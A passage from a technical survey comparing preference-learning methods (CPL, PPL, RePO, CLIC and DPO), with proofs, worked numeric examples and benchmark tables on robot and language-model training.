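in every state, where the sum runs over actions. In the Great Wall example, the advantages −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 have exponentials of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Add 1 to each advantage, and every comparison between the three answers comes out the same, but the exponentials now add up to 2.72. A network trained on those comparisons has no reason to find the valid set of numbers. For a robot with continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and Hejna and colleagues consider it intractable to enforce this on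 a large network.

Any policy meets the condition automatically because its probabilities add up to 1, so α log π has the right form at every step in CPL.

Hejna and colleagues also prove that any function that meets the condition is the optimal advantage for *some* reward. The proof uses the function itself as the reward, r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). The objective for any policy μ is then a sum of −α KL terms that measure how far μ is from π in each state. That sum can't exceed zero, and it equals zero only when μ is π. So π is optimal for this reward, the value of every state is zero, and the advantage equals the reward.

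"Contrastive Preference Learning" calls this property consistency and concludes that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward, however little data it has. The conclusion is true but weak, because any policy that gives every action some probability, even an untrained one, is optimal for some reward in this sense. Consistency rules out malformed advantage functions, but it doesn't show that the reward is close to the one people have in mind.

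The same proof weakens the argument against RLHF. If people choose by regret, a standard reward model trained on their choices will learn the optimal advantage, which researchers will then treat as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies this mistake. Hejna and colleagues show that in their setting the mistake is harmless if the fit is perfect, because using A* as the reward leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. The reinforcement learning stage is then unnecessary, since the advantage already identifies the best action in each state without looking ahead. In practice the fit is never perfect, and in tasks of variable length a constant error in the learned reward can change the best policy, as it did in the delivery tasks. Still, the case for CPL over RLHF seems to depend more on the heavy computation and instability of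 reinforcement learning than on RLHF having the wrong target.

### The convergence theorem

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers π* from an unlimited number of preferences, provided that people choose according to the regret model.

The proof starts from the fact that, with unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts the correct probability for every comparison. The error in the learned advantage is D(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − A*(s,a). If all the predicted probabilities are correct, the discounted sum of D must be the same for every segment. Two segments that are identical except for their last action have sums that differ only in the last term, so D must be the same for every action available in that last state. The learned advantages there are therefore the true ones plus some constant d. For both the learned and the true advantages, dividing by α, exponentiating and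 summing over the actions gives 1, so d must be 0. Repeating the argument backwards from the second-to-last action shows that D is zero throughout.

Hejna and colleagues prove the theorem slightly differently. They sum over the last action, use the fact that the exponentials add up to 1 to eliminate it, and repeat until they have eliminated the whole segment. As written, their proof works only for γ = 1 or for one-step segments. Discounting multiplies the last advantage by a power of γ, so the exponentials no longer add up to 1. The theorem still holds, because comparing segments that differ in one action avoids this problem.

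The guarantee that contrastive preference learning recovers the optimal policy π* requires unlimited comparisons of every possible segment, including bad ones, so that the data determine the exact probability of each choice. It also requires a policy flexible enough to represent π*. The robot experiments use segments of 64 steps with continuous actions, and no dataset could come close to covering all of those. With limited data, many different policies can fit the choices equally well.

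CPL learns the right probabilities only if the labels follow the regret model with the amount of noise it assumes. If each difference in advantage affected people's choices in the Great Wall example twice as strongly as the model assumes, CPL would still rank the answers correctly, but it would learn probabilities of (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

Finally, CPL requires knowing the discount factor γ that people use when they judge a segment. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it would be hard to explain to a rater what discount factor to use. Knox and colleagues add that, as psychologists and economists have found, people don't typically discount by a constant factor per step. Their theorem allows for an unknown γ because it covers fitting the reward and the discount factor together. CPL fixes γ in advance, so it loses that advantage.

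### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Because limited data leave the policy underdetermined, a policy can achieve a low CPL loss while giving high probability to actions that appear nowhere in the data. For a robot, such actions may lead to states it knows nothing about. Hejna and colleagues therefore use a variant with a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the rejected segment:

−log σ(α Σ_{τ+} γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − λ α Σ_{τ−} γ^t log π(a_t|s_t))

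Suppose training raises each segment's total log-probability by 1. With λ = 1, the original loss, the margin doesn't change. With λ = 0.5, the margin rises by 0.5α and the loss falls. The variant therefore favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions, even the rejected ones. If two comparisons have the same original loss, the variant gives a lower loss to the one whose preferred segment is more probable under the policy.

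The drawback is that the loss no longer corresponds to a model of how people choose. In the Great Wall example with λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the optimal policy would imply a 65% chance that people prefer action 1 to action 3 and an 11% chance of the reverse, but these should add up to 100%. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this variant, although Hejna and colleagues recommend it for limited data.

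### Segments from policies that are not optimal

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL measures the wrong regret. The optimal advantage gives the cost of an action on the assumption that everything afterwards goes optimally. But a segment usually comes from a policy that will go on to make more mistakes. Cho and colleagues call the policy that produced a segment its behaviour policy, π_b, and define regret as

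V*(s) − Q^{π_b}(s,a)

where Q^{π_b} is the expected total from taking action a and then following π_b.

For example, a robot arm might grip a mug by its handle. This is the best grip for a skilled policy, but a clumsy policy will drop the mug. The grip's optimal advantage is the same for both policies. Under Cho and colleagues' definition, the grip has more regret for the clumsy policy.

They call the resulting problem a likelihood mismatch. In their illustration, an optimal policy does better from state s₁, where it scores 20, and a weaker policy does better from s₂, where it scores 10. Preferences drawn from the two policies therefore conflict. If each segment is labelled with its policy, the learner can attribute the conflict to the weaker policy's mistakes. Without labels, a learner that assumes all the data came from an optimal policy has to attribute the conflict to randomness in the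 environment, so it assigns the wrong probabilities to the segments.

The correction relies on a formula for how much a weaker policy loses. In the one-step problem, following π instead of π* costs α KL(π‖π*). In a sequential problem this cost arises in every later state, and Cho and colleagues prove that the total is

Q*(s,a) − Q^{π_b}(s,a) = α D̄(π_b‖π*; s,a)

Here D̄ is the expected discounted sum of KL(π_b‖π*) over the states that π_b visits after taking action a in state s. Suppose α = 1, γ = 0.9 and an action leads to the Great Wall question. A policy that then answers like the recordings, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), has a KL divergence of 0.58 from the optimal (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This makes the action's Q-value lower by 0.9 × 0.58, about 0.53, than if the optimal policy answered.

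Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), replaces CPL's score for each step with

α [log π(a|s) − D̄(π_b‖π; s,a)]

For a preferred segment, the extra term pulls the learner towards the behaviour policy in the states that follow, and for a rejected segment it pushes the learner away. Calculating this term exactly would require running the behaviour policy forward from every step, so PPL approximates it by averaging over the next L steps of the recorded segment. When L = 0, PPL reduces to CPL.

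Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, which Hejna and colleagues also used. Some datasets came from a single policy with a success rate of about 50%, and others mixed in data from a policy that succeeded about 20% of the time. An automated expert labelled the pairs. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent, including a rerun of both methods on the data Hejna and colleagues released. "Dense" means the expert compared every pair of segments, and "sparse" means it made one comparison per segment.

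| Data | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|
| Released with CPL, dense | 64 | 65 |
| Released with CPL, sparse | 62 | 63 |
| New, one policy, dense | 51 | 68 |
| New, one policy, sparse | 51 | 72 |
| New, two policies, dense | 34 | 57 |
| New, two policies, sparse | 40 | 66 |

On the new data, PPL scores far higher than CPL. Its averages are also 3 to 8 points higher than those of P-IQL, which learns a reward model, then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data, and has about sixteen times as many parameters as PPL.

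### What defenders of CPL can answer

The obvious objection comes from the first two rows, which use the released data. The policies behind that data were also far from optimal, with success rates of around 50%, so the mismatch should have hurt CPL there too, but PPL gains only about one point. Cho and colleagues acknowledge two differences in how they made the new data. They kept what happened after each success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut out. They also skipped a step that retrains the expert's value estimates on the recorded data, so their labels may be noisier. Every method in the comparison used the same labels, but CPL could be more sensitive to noise, which would be a real weakness but a different one from the mismatch.

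Mixing policies also accounts for only a small part of the gap. PPL leads by 17 to 21 points when all the data come from one policy, and by 23 to 26 when they come from two.

There is also a theoretical reply to Cho and colleagues, who write that CPL treats the preferred segments as if an optimal policy had produced them. The convergence theorem makes no such assumption, and it requires comparisons of bad segments. The optimal advantage of an action does not depend on which policy took it, so CPL's likelihood is correct for segments from any mixture of policies, as long as the person labelling them judges each action by its optimal advantage. The likelihood is wrong if they judge by what the behaviour policy would go on to do. The objection is therefore about whoever provides the labels, whether people or an automated expert. In these experiments the expert was a policy trained to 100% success,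 and the labelling followed CPL's procedure, which seems to favour CPL's version of regret.

A variant of PPL raises further doubt about the source of PPL's gains. When the behaviour policy is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume that it always takes the recorded action. The extra term then reduces to an average of log π over the next L recorded actions. Each action is counted once directly and again in the averages for the steps before it, so the weight on an action rises from 1 at the start of the segment to 2 after L steps. The variant is therefore CPL with more weight on later actions, and it uses no information about which policy produced the data. Yet on data from a single policy it performs only slightly worse than full PPL, which seems to leave it well ahead of CPL. It falls further behind full PPL on the mixed data, where real policy labels matter more. These results give some support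 to the idea that knowing the behaviour policy helps, but much of PPL's lead probably has another cause.

### Regret in language models

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to chatbots that reason in steps. The state is the question plus the reasoning so far, and the action is the next step. They argue that a person who judges an unfinished piece of reasoning imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the model could have written instead. Immediate reward captures neither the continuation nor the comparison, because a half-finished proof on the right track has earned no reward yet, like the robot that moved towards the goal. Their evidence about people comes from cognitive psychology, including work on how people simulate the future, rather than from a test of fit like the one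 in the delivery study.

Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), scores a step of reasoning by

α [log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − D̄(π_b‖π; s,a)]

This is PPL's score with DPO's reference policy added. A complete response has no later steps, so D̄ is zero and the score is the same as DPO's. RePO can therefore differ from DPO only when people or programs compare partial responses. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and on datasets of human preferences.

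Whether the extra term belongs in the score depends on which continuation the rater has in mind. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a rater prefers one partial answer if they expect the reasoning to go well and the other if they expect it to go badly. RePO assumes that the rater expects what the behaviour policy would do. A mathematics teacher might instead ask whether a competent student could finish the proof from here, which is closer to CPL's optimal advantage. RePO's assumption is easier to defend for automated labels. In a common procedure for mathematics, a program has the model finish the solution many times from a given step and labels the step by how often the answer is right. These labels depend on the policy that finishes the solution, so a good step will get a low score if the policy is weak.

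## The view that a correction marks out acceptable actions

With DPO and CPL, a person chooses between two existing options. A robot's teacher can often take the controls and show the robot a better movement, for example when the gripper is heading for the wrong side of a mug. This produces a pair (a+, a−), where a− is the action the robot was going to take and a+ is the one the teacher took instead. CLIC learns from these pairs. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues first posted the method as *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (2025) and retitled the paper *From Action Labels to Sets* in 2026.

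Behaviour cloning treats a+ as an exact target. They object that someone steering a robot arm by hand is rarely that precise. A flexible policy will also learn the teacher's errors.

A pairwise loss uses a−, which cloning discards, but only to rank the two actions. Suppose a robot has many possible actions, and its policy gives a+ a probability of 2% and a− 0.02%. With α = 1, the CPL loss for that step is 0.01, close to its minimum of zero, even though the other 98% of the probability could be on any other actions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, a follow-up to CLIC, suggest this as one reason why their robots performed worse with an added DPO loss than with plain imitation.

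CLIC's set of acceptable actions contains a+ and excludes a−, and the policy is trained to choose actions from that set. CLIC uses no reward or Bradley–Terry model.

### Half-spaces and balls

Robot actions are usually lists of numbers, such as the position to which the gripper should move, so it makes sense to talk about the distance between two of them. CLIC uses distance to build the set in two ways. The half-space contains every action that is at least as near to a+ as to a−:

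‖a − a+‖ ≤ ‖a − a−‖

The ball contains every action within a certain distance of a+:

‖a − a+‖ ≤ (1 − ε)‖a+ − a−‖

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the rejected action would sit exactly on the edge of the ball, so ε has to be larger than that to exclude it.

For an example in two dimensions, suppose the robot was going to move its gripper to (0, 0), in centimetres, and the teacher moved it to (3, 4), 5 cm away. The half-space is everything on the far side of the line 3x + 4y = 12.5 from (0, 0). With ε = 0.5, the ball has a radius of 2.5 cm. Suppose also that the best action, which nobody knows, is (4, 3).

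| Action | Distance to a+ | Distance to a− | In half-space | In ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), the best | 1.4 | 5.0 | yes | yes |
| (0, 4) | 3.0 | 4.0 | yes | no |
| (6, 0) | 5.0 | 6.0 | yes | no |
| (0, 2) | 3.6 | 2.0 | no | no |

Behaviour cloning would train the policy towards (3, 4), which is 1.4 cm from the best action. Both of CLIC's sets contain the best action, along with many worse ones.

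Further corrections narrow the set of acceptable actions. Suppose the robot next tries (1, 5), which is in both sets, and the teacher moves it to (4, 4). The new half-space keeps (4, 3) but excludes (0, 4), which is nearer to (1, 5) than to (4, 4). The two half-spaces together leave an unbounded wedge that still includes (6, 0), and it takes at least three half-spaces to enclose a region of the plane. The balls narrow the set faster. The second ball has a radius of only 1.6 cm because the second correction was smaller, and it lies almost entirely inside the first.

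The ball depends on the rejected action only through the distance from a+ to a−, so the robot could have erred by 5 cm in any direction and the ball would be the same. This lets Li, Chen and colleagues train on ordinary demonstrations, which have no rejected actions. They invent one at a fixed distance from each recorded action, only to set a tolerance. Sagheb and Losey (2025) also surround recorded demonstrations with sets, to imitate what the person meant to do. Unlike the ball, the half-space depends on the direction of the error as well as its size.

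Both constructions assume that distance is a fair guide to quality. If the edge of a table runs between (3, 4) and (4, 3), two actions that are close together can have very different results. Distance is also hard to define between two chatbot answers, and DPO does not need it.

### Training a policy to stay in the set

Write A for the set and π(A|s) for the total probability that the policy gives to the actions in it. The loss for one correction is

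−log π(A|s)

which is zero when the policy always acts in the set. For continuous actions, π(A|s) is an integral over the set, and it can be hard to compute. CLIC gets round this with a target distribution, which comes from Bayes' rule. The current policy is the prior, and the evidence is that the action should be in A:

π_target(a|s) = p(A|a,s) π(a|s) / Σ p(A|a′,s) π(a′|s)

Here p(A|a,s) is the probability that action a belongs to the set. In the simplest version it is 1 inside the set and 0 outside, so the target is the current policy with everything outside the set removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Training then minimises KL(π_target‖π) with the target held fixed.

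With the simple version, this is the same as minimising −log π(A|s). Inside the set, π_target/π equals 1/π(A|s) for every action, so the KL divergence is exactly −log π(A|s). The gradients match too, because

−Σ π_target(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −(1/π(A|s)) Σ_{a in A} ∇π(a|s) = −∇log π(A|s)

Robot policies in CLIC are often energy-based models, which are neural networks that output a number for each action, with lower numbers for more probable actions. Turning these numbers into probabilities would require a sum over all actions, so in practice the algorithm samples some candidates and normalises over those. The loss becomes

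Σ w_i [−log π(a_i|s)]

where the weight w_i is the target probability of candidate i. Each bracket is an InfoNCE loss that treats candidate i as the positive example and the other candidates as negatives. CLIC's loss is therefore a weighted sum of contrastive terms, apart from a constant that depends only on the weights.

Suppose there are four candidates with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two are in the set. The loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and the weights are 0.25, 0.75, 0 and 0. If the first candidate is a+, behaviour cloning would give it a weight of 1, but CLIC gives the other acceptable action three times as much weight as a+ because the policy already gave it three times the probability. One correction therefore doesn't show which actions within the set are better. Any improvement there has to come from other corrections whose sets include some of these actions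 and exclude others.

If the only candidates are a+ and a−, the loss becomes

−log[π(a+|s)/(π(a+|s) + π(a−|s))] = −log σ(log π(a+|s) − log π(a−|s))

which is the CPL loss for a single step with α = 1. So a pairwise loss is what remains of CLIC when nobody looks at any other actions.

CLIC is also close to behaviour cloning. With the target held fixed, minimising the KL divergence means imitating actions drawn from the target, which is cloning with different labels. Li, Chen and colleagues use it this way for diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point and don't readily give its probability. They let the policy generate an action, replace it with a+ whenever it leaves the set during this process, and train on the result with the ordinary cloning loss. Their policies output short sequences of actions, so each action has its own ball.

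### When corrections converge on the best action

*Beyond Behavior Cloning* claims a guarantee that the set of desired actions converges to the optimal ones, whether a state has one optimal action or several. For a single optimal action, the result follows from three conditions:

1. Every correction's set contains the optimal action.
2. The policy keeps trying the suboptimal actions that remain in the combined set, in every part of it.
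3. The teacher corrects a suboptimal action with at least some minimum probability.

Suppose the robot's possible actions lie in a bounded region, and consider those that the teacher would move by at least some distance d. Correcting one of these actions, a−, also removes every action within d/2 of it for the half-space, or within εd for the ball. A finite number of patches, each less than that distance across, can cover all these actions, and one correction anywhere in a patch removes the whole patch. If the policy keeps visiting the remaining patches and the teacher keeps correcting it, the corrections eventually remove every patch. The first condition ensures that the optimal action is not removed.

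The remaining set contains the optimal action and any others that the teacher would move by less than d. It shrinks to the optimal action alone only if the teacher is willing to make arbitrarily small corrections. A real teacher stops correcting once an action is good enough, so the set also keeps other actions that the teacher considers good enough.

The condition requires more than an occasional suboptimal action from the policy, because corrections in one part of the set may leave another part unchanged. Failing the condition may not matter much, though. If the policy never takes the actions in some part of the set, the set doesn't shrink there, but the robot doesn't make those mistakes either. However, a neural network trained on other states may start to take those actions later.

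The argument is harder to apply when a state has several optimal actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a ball around a leftward correction excludes every rightward action, and the intersection of the sets from leftward and rightward corrections may be empty. The argument then has to treat the two kinds of correction separately. This doesn't prevent training, which averages the loss over corrections and never computes their intersection. With equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest when the policy goes left half the time and right half the time, which is fine if both are optimal.

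### The ball shrinks to a point

As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks towards a+. If the robot has finitely many actions, the ball eventually contains only a+, and the loss is −log π(a+|s), which is the behaviour cloning loss.

With continuous actions the limit needs one more step, because the probability of landing in a tiny ball goes to zero. If the policy's probability density is smooth, that probability is roughly the density at a+ times the ball's volume, so

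−log π(A|s) ≈ −log π(a+|s) − log(volume of A)

In the example with a 5 cm correction, ε = 0.99 gives a ball with a radius of 0.05 cm, and the last term adds 4.85 to the loss. This term grows without limit as the ball shrinks, but it doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient approaches that of behaviour cloning. Li, Chen and colleagues checked this by running their version of the method with a radius of practically zero, and it performed about as well as the same diffusion policy trained by cloning.

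In this limit, the cloned policy imitates the teacher's corrections, so it imitates an optimal policy only if a+ is optimal. If the teacher's errors are random, a policy that outputs a single average action may still do well, because the errors cancel. A more flexible policy can reproduce the full spread of corrections, including the errors, and *Beyond Behavior Cloning* warns of overfitting with energy-based models in particular.

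CLIC can also approach this limit with ε unchanged. Suppose the teacher always corrects to the same action. The first ball in the example has a radius of 2.5 cm, and if the robot then acts within it, the next has a radius of at most 1.25 cm. After ten such corrections, the radius is below 0.005 cm. The set shrinks almost to a point because the robot's action gets closer to the teacher's.

### When the set misses the best action

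That helps only if the teacher is right. In the example, the best action is 1.4 cm from (3, 4). If the teacher always corrects to (3, 4), the first ball contains the best action but the second doesn't. From then on, more corrections concentrate the policy more tightly around the wrong action. The convergence argument no longer applies because its first condition has failed.

The sets exclude the best action under different conditions. A half-space contains the best action exactly when the correction helped, meaning that a+ is at least as near to the best action as a− was. The ball is stricter and contains the best action only if the teacher's error is no larger than (1 − ε) times the size of the correction. For the 5 cm correction in the example, the ball excludes the best action once ε exceeds about 0.72.

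The difference matters most when the teacher gives only a direction, such as "further left", which Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues call a relative correction. The algorithm then constructs a+ by moving a− a short way in that direction. If the best action is 5 cm away and the nudge is 1 cm, a ball around a+ can't reach it, and a cloned policy would learn to stop after 1 cm. The half-space contains the best action even if the teacher's direction is off by as much as 84 degrees. At a distance of 1 cm, the tolerance falls to 60 degrees. Within half a centimetre, the nudge overshoots so far that the half-space excludes the best action even if the direction is perfect, so the teacher must stop correcting before then or use smaller nudges.

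For corrections that give an actual action, Li, Chen and colleagues make the sets large enough to allow for error and let many of them overlap. They report that very small balls can hurt performance when corrections are noisy, because they may leave out the optimal action, and that very large ones do so because they give too little guidance. Between these extremes, the exact radius made little difference in their tests.

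Averaging the loss also limits the damage from a single bad set. Suppose a state has ten corrections, all different actions. Nine of their sets overlap in a region around the best action, and the tenth lies elsewhere. The average loss is lowest when the policy puts 90% of its probability on the shared region and 10% on the tenth set. A perfect behaviour clone would instead give each correction 10%, and perhaps none of them is the best action.

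This handles random error reasonably well, but it doesn't help when a teacher is wrong in the same way every time. If all ten sets miss the best action on the same side, they will overlap on a worse one, and no one could tell from the corrections.

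## When the two losses are the same function

DPO and CPL both take the difference between two scores, pass it through −log σ, and build the scores from log-probabilities. One formula covers both losses:

−log σ(score(τ+) − λ score(τ−)), with score(τ) = α Σ γ^t log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))

The temperature is α in CPL and β in DPO, but it does the same job in each. The other differences are as follows.

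| | DPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π_ref | the model before preference training | none |
| What people compare | one action each | segments, 64 steps long in the robot experiments |
| Starting state | the same for both options | can differ |
| Discount factor γ | none | the one that raters are assumed to use |
| Weight λ on the rejected side | 1 | 1, or less when data are limited |

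### One action from a shared state

Hejna and colleagues show in an appendix that DPO is a special case of CPL. They start from the optimal advantage,

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what it might be. If the interaction ends after one action, there is no next state, and the advantage is r(s,a) − V*(s). If both actions start from the same state, V*(s) cancels:

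A*(s,a+) − A*(s,a−) = r(s,a+) − r(s,a−)

In a one-step problem, people who choose by regret and people who choose by reward pick each option with the same probability. In the Great Wall example, the explained "no" is 1.79 higher than the "yes" in both reward (1.79 against 0) and advantage (−0.51 against −2.30).

The reference policy comes from the regulariser. Replacing CPL's entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes the advantage from α log π* to α log(π*/π_ref). Substituting this into the preference model gives the DPO loss.

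On the same pairs, plain CPL is the same loss as DPO with a uniform reference. A uniform reference over N actions gives each a probability of 1/N, so log(π/(1/N)) is log π + log N. The log N term appears in both scores and cancels when λ = 1, but only partly cancels when λ is below 1. With three actions, α = 1 and λ = 0.5, for example, the uniform reference adds 0.55 to every margin.

The two methods can predict the same preferences and still produce different policies. With unlimited comparisons of the three Great Wall answers, CPL produces (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while DPO with the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) produces (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). Both policies imply that people prefer the explained "no" to the "yes" six times in seven, and both reach the same minimum loss. DPO's policy gives more wrong answers than CPL's because its reference policy also gave more of them.

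### One pair under each loss

Suppose the temperature is 1 and a policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.5, the rejected action 0.25 and a third action 0.25. The reference policy gives the preferred action 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. CPL compares 0.5 with 0.25, so its margin is log 2. DPO first divides each probability by its reference value, which gives 2.5 and 0.625, so its margin is log 4. Behaviour cloning uses only the preferred action's probability, 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how strongly a training step raises log π(a+|s) and lowers log π(a−|s).

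| Loss | Margin | Value of the loss | Push up on a+ | Push down on a− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 0.69 | 0.405 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| CPL with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| DPO | 1.39 | 0.223 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |

The loss values are not comparable. DPO has the lowest loss here because the policy has already moved a long way from a reference that gave the rejected action twice the probability of the preferred one.

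The weights determine which pairs get the most training. DPO normally starts with a weight of 1/2 on every pair, whether or not the policy ranks it correctly. From the first step, CPL gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the policy started with a probability of 0.2 for the preferred option and 0.4 for the other, this pair would have a weight of 2/3 under CPL. With the probabilities swapped, it would have a weight of 1/3.

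The two losses also have different minima. Suppose four people in five choose a+ and the temperature is 1. DPO training has already converged, since σ(log 4) = 0.8, which matches the share of people who choose a+. Its final odds are the reference odds multiplied by the odds of people's choices, here 1:2 times 4:1, or 2:1. CPL training continues until the policy's odds are 4:1.

How the third action's probability changes depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. In the simplest case, each action has its own adjustable number, or logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A small CPL step changes the log-probabilities of the preferred, rejected and third actions in the proportions +3, −5 and −1. DPO changes them in the same proportions, with steps three fifths as large. Behaviour cloning changes them in the proportions +1, −1 and −1, so it lowers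 the third action's log-probability as much as the rejected one's.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less probable. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected response loses probability faster. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this decline as a late stage of DPO training.

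Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that one should expect it. If responses come from the reference policy, their average DPO score is

Σ π_ref(a|s) β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = −β KL(π_ref‖π)

This is zero when training starts and negative once the policy has changed. In the Great Wall example with β = 1, it is −0.27 at the optimum. π_ref is often a clone of the preferred responses. If the cloning was perfect, those responses are samples from π_ref, so their average log-probability has to fall. The same result follows from the behaviour cloning loss, because a perfect clone already has the lowest possible loss on the preferred responses and any change to it raises that loss.

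They checked this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. When they cloned the preferred summaries first, the scores of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them widened. When they skipped the cloning, the preferred summaries kept positive scores. CPL behaved similarly on a robot bin-picking task, where scores fell after cloning and rose without it.

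The argument is about an average, so it doesn't predict what will happen to any one response. It also doesn't rule out other causes. For example, Lv and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which the two responses share many tokens, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's.

Their own remedy, mutual information optimisation (MIO), scores each response separately. If u is π/π_ref for the preferred response and v is the same ratio for the rejected one, the loss is

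log(1 + 1/u) + ½ log(1 + u) + ½ log(1 + v)

The terms in u are smallest at u = 2, so on their own they give the preferred response a target of twice its reference probability, however improbable the rejected response becomes. DPO has no such target, because multiplying u and v by the same number leaves its margin unchanged.

### Whole responses as sequences of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so one can also treat a response as a segment in which each state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each action is the next token. RLHF uses both descriptions. The reward model usually scores the complete response as a single action, and PPO then updates the policy token by token. *From r to Q* calls this a contradiction and sets out to derive DPO at the token level.

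The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

log(π(response)/π_ref(response)) = Σ log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))

Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 under the reference. The log-ratios of the tokens are 0.22, 0.47 and 0, which add up to 0.69. The probabilities of the complete response are 0.36 and 0.18, and the logarithm of their ratio is also 0.69.

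When γ = 1, multiplying the right-hand side by α gives CPL's score for a segment with a reference policy. For complete, single responses to a prompt, multi-step CPL with a reference is therefore the same loss as DPO. Hejna and colleagues describe this version of CPL as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. It also applies to robots and to conversations with several turns.

The robot experiments tested this variant with a behaviour clone of the data as the reference. The simulated raters judged segments by the advantage under an entropy bonus, which doesn't quite match the variant's regulariser. In a one-step problem the regulariser doesn't affect people's choices, but over many steps it changes the value of later states and so which actions have the most regret. The paper reports that the variant still worked in many settings.

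*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses the same loss for simulated control tasks where some behaviour is dangerous. In addition to giving preferences, people label each segment as safe or unsafe. Training raises the scores of safe segments relative to the average and lowers those of unsafe ones, and the method treats this as a constraint on the policy.

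Plain CPL is less suited to text because it has no reference, so each extra token lowers a response's score. A reference that is uniform over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens adds 11.5 per token, or 115 for a response that is ten tokens longer. The equivalence between plain CPL and DPO with a uniform reference, which was exact for single actions, therefore holds only if both responses have the same length, as robot segments do but chatbot answers don't. A trained reference model corrects much of the length effect because it also gives long responses low probabilities.

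### Why the advantages add up to the reward

DPO assumes that people compare responses by total reward, while CPL assumes that they compare them by total advantage. These assumptions are equivalent when the responses are complete and share the same prompt.

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the next state is certain. With γ = 1, the advantage of a token is

A*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

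Add these up over a response of T tokens, and the value of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends are left:

Σ A*(s_t,a_t) = Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V*(s_T) − V*(s_0)

No reward follows a finished response, so V*(s_T) = 0. The total advantage is then the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. *From r to Q* argues in the other direction, from total reward to the DPO loss.

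The Great Wall example shows this if the answer takes up to two steps. The model first writes "no" or "yes". A "yes" ends the answer, but after a "no" the model can explain or stop. The model receives the reward when the answer ends. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the value is log 10 (2.303) at the prompt and log 9 (2.197) after "no".

| Step | Reward | Advantage | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
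| "no" | 0 | −0.105 | 0.9 |
| explanation, after "no" | 1.79 | −0.405 | 0.67 |
| stop, after "no" | 1.10 | −1.099 | 0.33 |
| "yes" | 0 | −2.303 | 0.1 |

The two advantages of the explained answer add up to −0.51, which was its advantage when the complete answer was a single action.

The values in the middle of the sum cancel only for the optimal advantage. They don't cancel if regret also includes the mistakes that the behaviour policy is likely to make next, as Cho and colleagues propose. Suppose the answers come from a policy that explains only 40% of its "no" answers. The regret of writing "no" rises by 0.15 even if the model goes on to explain, so the total for the explained answer is 0.66 instead of 0.51. A token-by-token version of their method would therefore differ from DPO even on complete responses.

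### What the token scores mean

Writing "no" and writing "yes" both have an immediate reward of 0, but their advantages are −0.105 and −2.303. A policy that learns from comparisons of complete answers therefore also learns which token mattered. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment.

*From r to Q* proves more generally that any token-by-token reward that explains people's choices between complete responses is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Two rewards are equivalent here if they differ by Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) at every step, for some function Φ of the state. These differences also telescope, so you can't tell from complete responses whether a reward arrived early or late. The optimal policy is the same in both cases.

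As a test, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. This result is encouraging but qualitative, and it comes from hand-made examples, so the researchers ask for larger studies.

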